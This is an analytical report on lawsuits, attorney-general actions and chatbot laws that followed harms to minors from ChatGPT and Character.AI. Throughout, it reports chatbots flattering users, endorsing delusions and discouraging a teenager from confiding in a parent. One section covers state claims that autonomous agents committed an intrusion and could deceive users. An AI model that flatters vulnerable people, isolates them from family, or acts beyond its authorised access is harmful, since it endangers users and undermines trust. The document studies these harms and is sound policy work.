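*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) gives more detail about an October test in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. In each country, researchers linked a simulated 13-year-old's account to a parent's account and waited at least a day before testing. They judged 49 of the chatbot's 120 first answers (41%) harmful. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had still received nothing at least five days after testing ended.

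Four accounts are too few to estimate how often the alerts work. If each account had the same chance of producing an alert, getting alerts from two of the four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The researchers also deliberately chose high-risk questions, so the 41% figure doesn't measure how often answers are harmful in ordinary use. But OpenAI had designed the alerts for these situations, and two accounts produced none, which is enough to show that a parent can't rely on them.

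### The plan for an adult mode

While OpenAI was tightening its rules for teenagers, it planned to relax them for adults. In October 2025, about two weeks after the parental controls appeared, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Letting adults choose for themselves is reasonable, but an erotic chatbot might also encourage the kind of attachment OpenAI had said it wanted to limit.

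The company delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the company's staff, advisers and investors had opposed it. The chatbot harms may well have made them more cautious, since attachment had been central to several of the lawsuits. But the plan shows that, within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, Altman was still willing to make ChatGPT more intimate for adults.

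### Privacy and the adults left exposed

Age checks collect information about everyone to find the minors. Ambrose opposes requiring them for all users and proposes a "child flag" instead. Parents would mark a phone or computer as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag. Adults would not have to prove their age, and parents would need to set the flag only once per device. But parents could choose whether to use it, so like parental controls, it would miss children whose parents never set it up.

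OpenAI responds to the privacy concern by saying it never sees the documents. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes selfies and identity documents within seven days and passes on only age information. That reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't settle the objection to age prediction itself, which may use the general topics people discuss. Adults can stop OpenAI from estimating their age this way by verifying it, which means giving Persona a selfie or an identity document.

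Users' conversations reveal more about them than a birthdate does. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, as Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. According to Brinsa, a bidder has offered $10 million for assets including the app and users' conversations, on the condition that these can be transferred without asking users for consent again. The sale could give a company they have never heard of ownership of what they confided to characters.

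Jain mainly criticized Character.AI's ban for leaving the chatbots' design unchanged. She argued that adults could become just as dependent as minors, and that the ban gave the company no new reason to build its chatbots differently. Kathleen Farley, a trade association lawyer, defended the ban as a company's free choice about its audience, comparable to age ratings for films. Her defense addresses who should set the limit, but not Jain's point about adults, who made up six of the seven alleged victims in the November 2025 suits against OpenAI.

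Most of these measures restrict who may use the product and when, or tell another person about a crisis, but leave the product itself much the same. OpenAI went further by retraining its default model for all users and setting rules against romance, dependence and implied feelings. Those rules also cover everyone, at least on paper, but the strictest versions apply only to teenagers. When a user with a verified birthdate turns 18, the account leaves ChatGPT for Teens.

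## What lawsuits and state attorneys general have changed

OpenAI and Character.AI introduced many of their protections for minors while families were suing them, but no court had ordered the companies to do so. By early December 2026, dozens of private plaintiffs and at least ten governments had sued OpenAI alone, but no verdict had been publicly reported in any case about chatbot harm. The lawsuits have so far changed companies' behaviour more than they have changed the law, though the newest ones could affect much more than chatbots.

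### What plaintiffs have to prove

Most private plaintiffs make several claims at once, because each requires different proof.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Example of an allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, and the design caused the harm | ChatGPT's memory and flattery made users dependent on it |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users | OpenAI gave no clear warning about dependency |
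| Negligence | The company owed the person a duty of care and caused harm by not taking reasonable care | OpenAI released a model without adequate safety tests |
| Wrongful death | One of these wrongs caused a death, for which relatives can claim | Parents sue over a child's suicide |
| Deceptive claims of safety | The company misled the public about its product | OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |

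A plaintiff suing over a defective product can often rely on strict liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless. This helps in suits against AI developers, which may be able to show that they tested a model at length before it behaved badly.

Governments mainly claim deception. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from a lawyer's newsletter, explains that under state consumer-protection laws an attorney general doesn't have to prove that any particular consumer was harmed. A state can therefore win without proving that a chatbot caused a death, which is the hardest thing to prove in many private cases.

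### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders and Google in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow a claim. The court's order of May 21, 2025, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), therefore leaves open whether the chatbot caused Sewell Setzer's death.

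The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive a chatbot's words. The judge agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' rights, but said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The company had compared its characters with those in video games, but the judge said courts protect games because they communicate ideas, so the comparison alone was not enough. She also cited an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a human makes any expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI model. The judge was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could have raised the argument again later.

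The defendants also argued that product-liability law did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products, but a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product after a crash, because the plaintiff blamed the app's design. The judge in *Garcia* followed this distinction and allowed Garcia to sue over design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

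Sycophancy is hard to classify as either expression or design, because each flattering sentence is expression but the training that makes flattery common is a design choice. Plaintiffs who blame the training have a better chance under this ruling, though they would need evidence from inside the company.

The judge also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, because Google had allegedly supplied computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs. If other courts agree, companies that provide computing power to AI developers could have a reason to ask how safe their customers' products are.

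*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that the defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would encourage lawyers to bring more cases. He thought such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope, or might eventually let them overwhelm the AI industry. More cases followed, but Adam Raine's death and the reports of delusions would probably have led to some of them anyway.

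In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). As a result, no jury decided what had caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find the ruling's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

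### The cases against OpenAI in California

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, seeking damages and a court order that would rewrite the company's policies. Their requests, which AI policy writer Dean Ball lists in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, include age verification for all users, parental controls, reports to parents when children express suicidal thoughts, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

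Within five months, OpenAI had introduced weaker versions of the first three. It appears to have announced nothing like the independent audits, which would have changed the company most by having an outsider check its safeguards every three months.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, which had also brought Garcia's case, filed the seven suits of November 2025. They then asked a court to coordinate these with the Raines' suit, so that one judge could manage the shared evidence and legal arguments. In the petition, they blame ChatGPT's memory, human mannerisms, sycophancy, constant availability and tendency to prolong conversations, all of which the Raines had listed in almost the same words.

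A judge of the Superior Court of California granted the request for coordination on February 3, 2026 (*Order Re*, 2026). With four later additions, the order covered twelve cases, now called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and a bank that had brought another case opposed it. They may have objected partly to the delay, since the Raines had sued more than two months before the others and the order put every case on hold until the proceeding had its own trial judge. Ten days after the order, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the litigation, before a trial judge could consider whether it was defective.

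Plaintiffs have continued to file suits. Tech Justice Law expects the three suits it filed in October 2026 to join the same proceeding. Besides product liability and negligence, the plaintiffs allege manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide. Other lawyers are trying different theories. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who claim that the chatbot effectively practised medicine without a licence when it planned how their daughter should reduce her medication. As of early December 2026, the coordinated cases had no public trial date.

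### How OpenAI defends itself

In the Raine case, OpenAI points to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and the many times ChatGPT urged him to get help. Ball notes that, even by his parents' account, Adam repeatedly got around the chatbot's safeguards by misleading it about why he was asking. A company can reasonably argue that it isn't responsible for every way a determined user defeats its precautions. But product-liability law generally expects makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, which includes a teenager lying to a chatbot.

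Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green raise the related defence that providing information on request differs from encouraging someone to act on it. A person could find much of this information in a library. The defence is stronger for factual answers than for messages that allegedly discouraged Adam from talking to his mother.

OpenAI's position is different when a user harms someone else. In the Florida State University suit that Law360 describes, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn. The judge in *Garcia* rejected a similar argument about duty at an early stage, but Setzer was himself a user of the product, unlike most shooting victims. OpenAI also argues in the Florida State suit that it could not have known the attacker's plans. That argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had allegedly identified the attacker's account months earlier.

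In response to the states' suits, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry. The call for industry-wide policies partly changes the subject, but lawsuits do have a related weakness. They tend to target the largest and richest company, although some smaller companion services had far weaker protections.

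### Governments take up the cases

Kentucky's suit against Character.AI gave other states an early model. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* argued that they could adapt the suit's legal theories to their own consumer-protection, privacy and children's laws.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Its complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), opens by disputing one of the company's web pages for parents. The state accuses OpenAI of deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to the community as a whole. It also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The state is seeking remedies including damages, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

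Florida's lawyers also use OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had become sycophantic as evidence against the company, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. OpenAI's account of the failure helped outsiders understand how its training had gone wrong, but its use in the lawsuit may lead other companies to publish less about their failures. Judges could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a sign of reasonable care.

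Later in June, OpenAI said it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The Innovation Attorney puts the number of states at 42. In September, British Columbia, where the Tumbler Ridge shooting took place, also sued the company.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The states coordinated their work, shared outside lawyers and used many identical passages. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), who are suing the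 best-known AI developer even though President Trump, the leader of their party, opposes slowing AI development. Protecting children gives them a reason to sue without taking a position on AI in general.

### From flattery to misbehaving agents

The October suits are most unusual in combining claims about sycophancy and child safety with claims about autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states accuse OpenAI of exposing the public to agents that might commit computer crimes or deceive their users. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests such agents.

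Officials took a legal route because of one AI harm, and that route is now available for a different and potentially larger one. The last link of the warning-shot hypothesis requires this kind of reuse, which is rare. Deception law allows it because the states' basic accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they weren't. That accusation can cover both a flattering chatbot and an agent that breaks into another company's computers, even though the technical problems have little in common.

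The chatbot harms were probably a major reason for the suits, since most of the examples concern violence, suicide, delusions and bad medical advice. But the evidence about agents came from the intrusion, and without it the states would have had much less reason to mention agents. No court has yet decided whether those claims can proceed.

The states could also win without making AI much safer. A company that broke the law by exaggerating how safe its AI is can comply by promising less. A court-ordered safeguard would do more, but a judge would need to decide what a safe agent is, which developers haven't settled.

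### What the states borrowed from the case against Meta

In 2023, 42 attorneys general took legal action against Meta, alleging that its social media products harmed children. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that trials in New Mexico and California state courts ended in verdicts against prominent social media companies in March 2026. Meta settled with states in August for $18 billion, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Newsroom America reports that the states won $942 million from Meta, a figure that may cover only some of the payments.

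The suits against OpenAI reuse much of that approach. In both sets of cases, states say a company promised parents safety, designed its product to hold children's attention, and collected their data without proper consent. They present sycophancy as a way to keep people engaged, much like an endless feed of videos.

The comparison helps plaintiffs because ChatGPT's messages come from OpenAI's own model, whereas most posts on Instagram come from other users. It is less useful for understanding the April 2025 failure, because it makes the public more likely to blame only greed when OpenAI may also have lost control of its model's behaviour. Either explanation can support a negligence claim, since releasing a product whose behaviour the company can't predict may itself be careless.

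This borrowing of legal arguments also supports the view that preparation decides how people respond to a warning. The Social Media Victims Law Center had existed since 2021, and its lawyers already knew how to argue that an app was a defective product, so they could file quickly when chatbot cases appeared. Nobody had spent years preparing an equally usable legal case about AI systems that exceed their instructions.

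### Dean Ball's case for learning through lawsuits

Ball has often criticised liability law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that many innovations, from rocket launches to social media, have depended on limits on liability. But soon after the Raines sued, Ball described their case as the liability system "working as designed".

Ball's argument starts from OpenAI's own policy of iterative deployment, under which some releases will hurt people. In the United States, lawsuits are one way society discusses such harms. Courts deal with injuries that have already happened, whereas legislators and researchers have to predict them, and they had missed sycophancy. Ball points out that it appears nowhere in the European Union's AI Act, Colorado's broad AI law or the main California safety bills of the time, and that researchers had better methods for measuring bioweapon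 risk than for deciding how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager.

This is good evidence that lawsuits can reveal neglected problems. It is weaker evidence that they reveal the most important ones, because courts can consider only harms that have already happened and that someone is able to sue over. Researchers would be right to prepare for a serious bioweapon attack even if one never happened.

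Ball recognises that plaintiffs can abuse the system. He wants legislation to guide judges, and technical standards that define reasonable care for chatbots used by children or people in distress. He also asks what happens when someone runs a freely available model on a home computer, where no developer can monitor the conversation. A family might then be unable to sue anyone who could have intervened.

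### Secret settlements, slow courts and uninsurable harms

Other developers could learn very little from the *Garcia* settlement. They have the allegations, some messages and one preliminary ruling, but they don't know what a jury would have considered reasonable care, or even how much the defendants paid. The settlement may still make the defendants more careful, since they know the amount, and a confidential payment may be the best outcome for a grieving family.

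Lawsuits are also slow. The Raine suit was fifteen months old in early December 2026, and in that time OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and later models. The states took about three years to reach a settlement in their action against Meta. At that pace, the October suits would end in late 2029. A judgment about GPT-4o could still establish a general duty to test for emotional dependence, but it would come too late to influence several generations of models. The threat of a lawsuit works faster, as OpenAI's parental controls showed, but a company that responds only to the threat can choose the cheapest measures that make it look responsible.

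Another difficulty is that companies may be unable to pay for very large harms. On AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that AI developers impose risks on people who have no dealings with them, and that liability could make the developers bear the cost. Suppose an accident kills a million people and a court values each life at $10 million. The damages would be $10 trillion, but Florida's complaint values OpenAI at just over $850 billion. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the expected harm is $100 billion, while the company's expected loss is at most about $8.5 billion. A company that considered only its own losses would refuse to spend $20 billion to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent five times as much expected harm. If the accident disabled the courts or killed everyone, the company would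 pay nothing.

A near miss has the opposite problem, because it may do little damage even when it reveals a great danger. Weil has proposed punitive damages for such cases, so that a developer whose system causes a modest harm also pays for the catastrophe it could plausibly have caused. That would give warning shots a direct financial effect. But courts would have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

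Scholars also disagree about how strict liability for AI should be. After the July 2026 intrusion, Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposed applying the rule for exceptionally dangerous activities, under which a developer would pay for harm no matter how careful it had been. Ramakrishnan, of Yale Law School, prefers negligence because it is flexible and takes account of the benefits that risky technology brings to others. Strict liability would make it easier to recover damages, but under either rule a company could not pay more than it owns. For reasons like this, an article in Lawfare concludes that regulation is probably the better tool for the most advanced AI, with lawsuits filling the gap until legislators act.

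## What legislatures and regulators did

American states began to pass chatbot laws within a year of the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, which is very fast for technology law. Most of the laws require companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, refer suicidal users to help, and restrict what minors can do. Only a few deal with flattery. Many members of Congress proposed bills, but the House and Senate backed different ones.

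### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first companion chatbot law on October 13, 2025, and it took effect the following January. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT can count as a companion because the definition depends on what a product can do. The law exempts bots used only for purposes like customer service or technical help, some voice-activated speakers, and video game characters that can't talk about subjects like self-harm.

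Some of the duties protect every user. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it isn't one. The company must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

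Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a court counted each missed reminder as a violation, a teenager who should have received 50 reminders but got none could claim $50,000 without proving the dollar value of the injury. The teenager would still have to show that the missing reminders caused an injury.

The law is weaker than this list suggests because it requires a protocol but sets no minimum for how often the protocol has to work. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so the company might have met the referral requirement in his case. The reminders may have little effect, since Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies also sway people who believe an AI wrote them.

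State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the law, cited both deaths. His office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* describes how Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, campaigned with him and testified for the bill, and how he wrote to every member of the legislature after learning about Raine. But AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) dates the proposal to January 30, 2025, three months after Garcia sued and almost seven months before the Raines did. Setzer's death may well have prompted the bill, but Raine's can only have helped it pass. The bill probably needed little help, since the final votes were 33 to 3 and 59 to 1.

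### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a bill that dealt with sycophancy directly. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have banned companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour:

1. Encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating.
2. Offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help.
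3. Encouraging the child to harm others or break the law.
4. Having sexually explicit conversations.
5. Putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety.
6. Pursuing engagement at the expense of the other five safeguards.

The legislature's analysis of the bill described OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update and attributed sycophancy to reinforcement learning that favours pleasing users in the short term. Some legislators had therefore learned a technical lesson from the incidents as well as an emotional one. The last item on the list came closer than anything in SB 243 to regulating what companies optimise their products for.

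Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. Industry groups led by the Computer and Communications Industry Association made a similar argument. They pointed out that a chatbot can't detect that a question about losing weight comes from someone with an eating disorder, and that it should sometimes take a child's beliefs into account, as when a seven-year-old asks about Santa Claus.

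The objection was reasonable, because no current language model could meet the "not foreseeably capable" standard. Even GPT-5.4, which did very well in the test by Moore and colleagues, endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of its replies, so it was foreseeable that this would happen again. But legislators could have kept the list and required companies to take reasonable measures against each behaviour, which is roughly what they did a year later.

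Lobbyists had influenced both bills. CalMatters (2025) reported that the same industry association began supporting SB 243 after it was amended, while two child-safety groups dropped their support and backed AB 1064 instead because they thought the amended SB 243 conceded too much. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* described the outcome as largely a victory for technology groups that had lobbied aggressively. The weaker bill became law even though Raine's death had been national news for seven weeks by then.

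### Adam's Law

Newsom had promised to work on a new bill to replace the one he vetoed. Early in 2026 the vetoed bill's sponsor, the child-safety group Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), other campaigners objected to the measure and to how it had been proposed, and Common Sense Media and OpenAI put it on hold. Legislators then used its framework for SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which passed by 39 to 0 and 64 to 4.

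The text of SB 1119 (GovBuddy, 2026) goes much further than SB 243. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, a child's account will have no memory between conversations, no push notifications, and limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. If a child appears to be in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the company must notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line.

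Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging them from confiding in an appropriate adult, or offering "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

Several of these rules closely match the Raines' allegations about memory, long conversations and their son's isolation from his family. A rule against claiming emotions could not have come from a social media bill, although time limits and notification rules easily could have. The rules therefore support the sponsors' account that the law responds to chatbot harms. The law also reflects older ambitions. In his office's *A Victory for Children*, Senator Steve Padilla says he wants to prevent "another repeat of the social media disaster".

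The wording on flattery became narrower as the bill progressed. A June version defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires mainly to keep the user engaged, and it restricted validation that was likely to impair the user's own judgement. The final text mentions only praise and flattery. A chatbot that agrees with a teenager's delusion without offering praise might not break that rule, although it could break another one. But a court can apply the new wording without finding out why the company trained the chatbot as it did.

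Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that negligently broke one rule for 10,000 children could owe $50 million. Families may be slightly worse off than under SB 243, because they can recover only actual damages, with no $1,000 minimum. Claims for emotional harm also require serious distress.

Large companies must also pay for an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably leaves out most dedicated companion services, including any successor to Character.AI. Read literally, Adam's Law also appears to leave a six-month gap in the special rules for minors. It deletes the ones in SB 243, and California laws normally take effect on January 1, but most of the replacements don't start until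 July.

### What other states require

Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Far fewer became law. The best recent figure for states with a law on companion or conversational chatbots is twelve, though counts differ slightly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives a total of twelve but names only eleven. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists the same eleven as of June and adds that Hawaii's governor was likely to sign a twelfth. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* includes Hawaii.

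Most of the laws apply to chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

| Law | Reminders that the chatbot is AI | Other features | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S-3008C (2025) | Every three hours for all users | Crisis referrals | November 2025 |
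| California SB 243 | Every three hours for known minors | Crisis protocol; $1,000 minimum damages per violation | January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | Crisis protocol also covers eating disorders | January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Every three hours for minors | Crisis protocol; $1,000 damages per violation | January 2027 |
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Every three hours for minors | Crisis referrals; broad definition of a chatbot | July 2027 |
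| Idaho SB 1297 | Every three hours for minors | Crisis referrals; broad definition of a chatbot | July 2027 |

New York acted before California (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025) and before the public had heard of Adam Raine. Its second law, which Governor Hochul signed in October 2026, builds on the language of AB 1064, a California bill that had failed about a year earlier. New York's ban on chatbots flattering children will take effect six months before California's.

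Support for these laws crossed party lines. Republican Idaho and Nebraska enacted them in the same year as Democratic Washington and Oregon, but Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed a chatbot bill in June.

### Who wrote the bills

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identified bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's but were easier on companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded products from Google and Meta. They also limited who could sue, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Several applied the rules for children only when a company had strong evidence of a user's age.

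Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The bills' similar wording suggests some coordination but doesn't prove that Google wrote them, since legislators often copy each other. A trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI criticised the age provisions, arguing that Hawaii's could force companies to verify ages or collect excessive data about users. Five of the six states later enacted chatbot laws, though amendments may have changed some of these provisions.

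By September, McQue was reporting for NPR that Google was helping to write state chatbot laws while pushing for loopholes. Google has also published a proposal for a federal law, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which recommends disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and protocols that direct users to help when they ask about self-harm. Much of this resembles what the states have enacted. A company can sincerely support such rules and still prefer them to rules on flattery or engagement, which would affect every conversation.

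In Colorado, public anger over harms to children gave legislators a reason to regulate chatbots, but the harms did not determine what the law would contain, and industry helped draft the bill. Its sponsor, Representative Sean Camacho, told KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps to protect* (2026) that he introduced it because constituents had reported serious harm to their children. He said it was the subject people most wanted to discuss, apart from a state tax measure. The Miami Herald reports that a state senator later invoked the death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta to strengthen the bill's rules on sexual content. Yet Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, fought the bill, which passed the Senate 24 to 11.

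### The case against the bills

Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, accepts that child suicides and violent shootings show a clear need for effective rules, but objects that legislators are reusing ideas that did not work for social media. ITIF counts universal age checks, warning labels, time limits, bans for all minors and "scapegoating" sycophancy among the mistakes. It favours parental controls, clear definitions, more research and rules for conversations about suicide.

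Some of this criticism is persuasive. A reminder every three hours is much like a warning label, and it probably would not have helped Allan Brooks, who repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his discovery was real and was wrongly told that it was. Complying with rules that differ by state also costs small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. California has partly followed Ambrose's advice on age in Adam's Law, which relies on a signal that parents set up on a child's device.

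The criticism is weaker on sycophancy, given the experimental evidence that it affects people's judgement. The problem is real, though legislators may have defined it poorly.

### Congress, the FTC and the White House

The FTC moved first. Its orders of September 11, 2025, used Section 6(b), which lets the agency demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Such studies can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

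Members of Congress proposed several different approaches:

| Proposal | Main idea | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban companion chatbots for minors | Approved by the Senate Judiciary Committee in spring 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Require family accounts that let parents control children's use | Introduced in April 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Set federal rules on safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced on June 23, 2026 |
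| KIDS Act | Combine many online safety and privacy measures | Passed by the House on June 30, 2026 |

Most of these bills had support from both parties. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz led the CHATBOT Act (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff sponsored the SAFE KIDS Act (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). The GUARD Act is the strictest of the four. Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* reported after the bill's committee vote that the full Senate had not scheduled a date to consider it.

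In August 2026, a Senate committee approved four bills on addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the vote set up a clash with the House, whose package several senators had called "toothless". Both chambers agreed that children needed protection but disagreed on how much. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Protecting Kids from GenAI* (2026) describes another dispute, over whether the House package should pre-empt state privacy and child-protection laws. If it did, a weak federal law could leave children with less protection than some states already give them.

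The White House generally wants to limit state regulation of AI. In a December 2025 executive order, it told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation*. But MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the administration asked Congress not to pre-empt state rules protecting children from harmful chatbots.

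The exception is probably one of the most important political effects of the chatbot harms, although concern about children and social media must also have contributed. It may also keep state laws narrow, because states can expect the administration to tolerate rules for minors but risk a lawsuit or a federal override if they regulate how companies train models for everyone.

### Rules outside the United States

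In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts with users emotionally. The draft went further than most American laws because it would stop companies from making psychological control or dependence a design goal, which would protect adults too. Companies would also have to remind users to pause after two hours, respond to signs of dependence, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. A rule about design goals addresses the cause of sycophancy more directly than a reminder does, but regulators would need to examine companies' internal work to enforce it.

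The European Union passed a general AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, before most of the harms became public. It bans some manipulative AI, including systems that exploit a person's age or disability and cause significant harm. A separate duty to tell people when they are talking to AI was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

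Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was written mainly for social media and search engines, so it did not clearly cover every private conversation with a chatbot. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual and self-harm content. The Australian regulator also used its existing powers to question companion services.

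### Faster than social media law, so far

SB 243 became law eight and a half months after it was proposed and less than three years after ChatGPT's launch. Social media laws took longer. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and California did not restrict addictive feeds for minors until 2024. Britain passed the Online Safety Act almost five years after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died after seeing self-harm content online, became national news in January 2019, compared with just under a year between Garcia's lawsuit and SB 243.

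Experience with social media explains much of the difference in speed. Campaigners were already organised, and legislators regretted having waited and could borrow existing provisions on age checks and notifications. The response to chatbot harms therefore doesn't show that legislators would move as quickly on an AI problem without a similar precedent.

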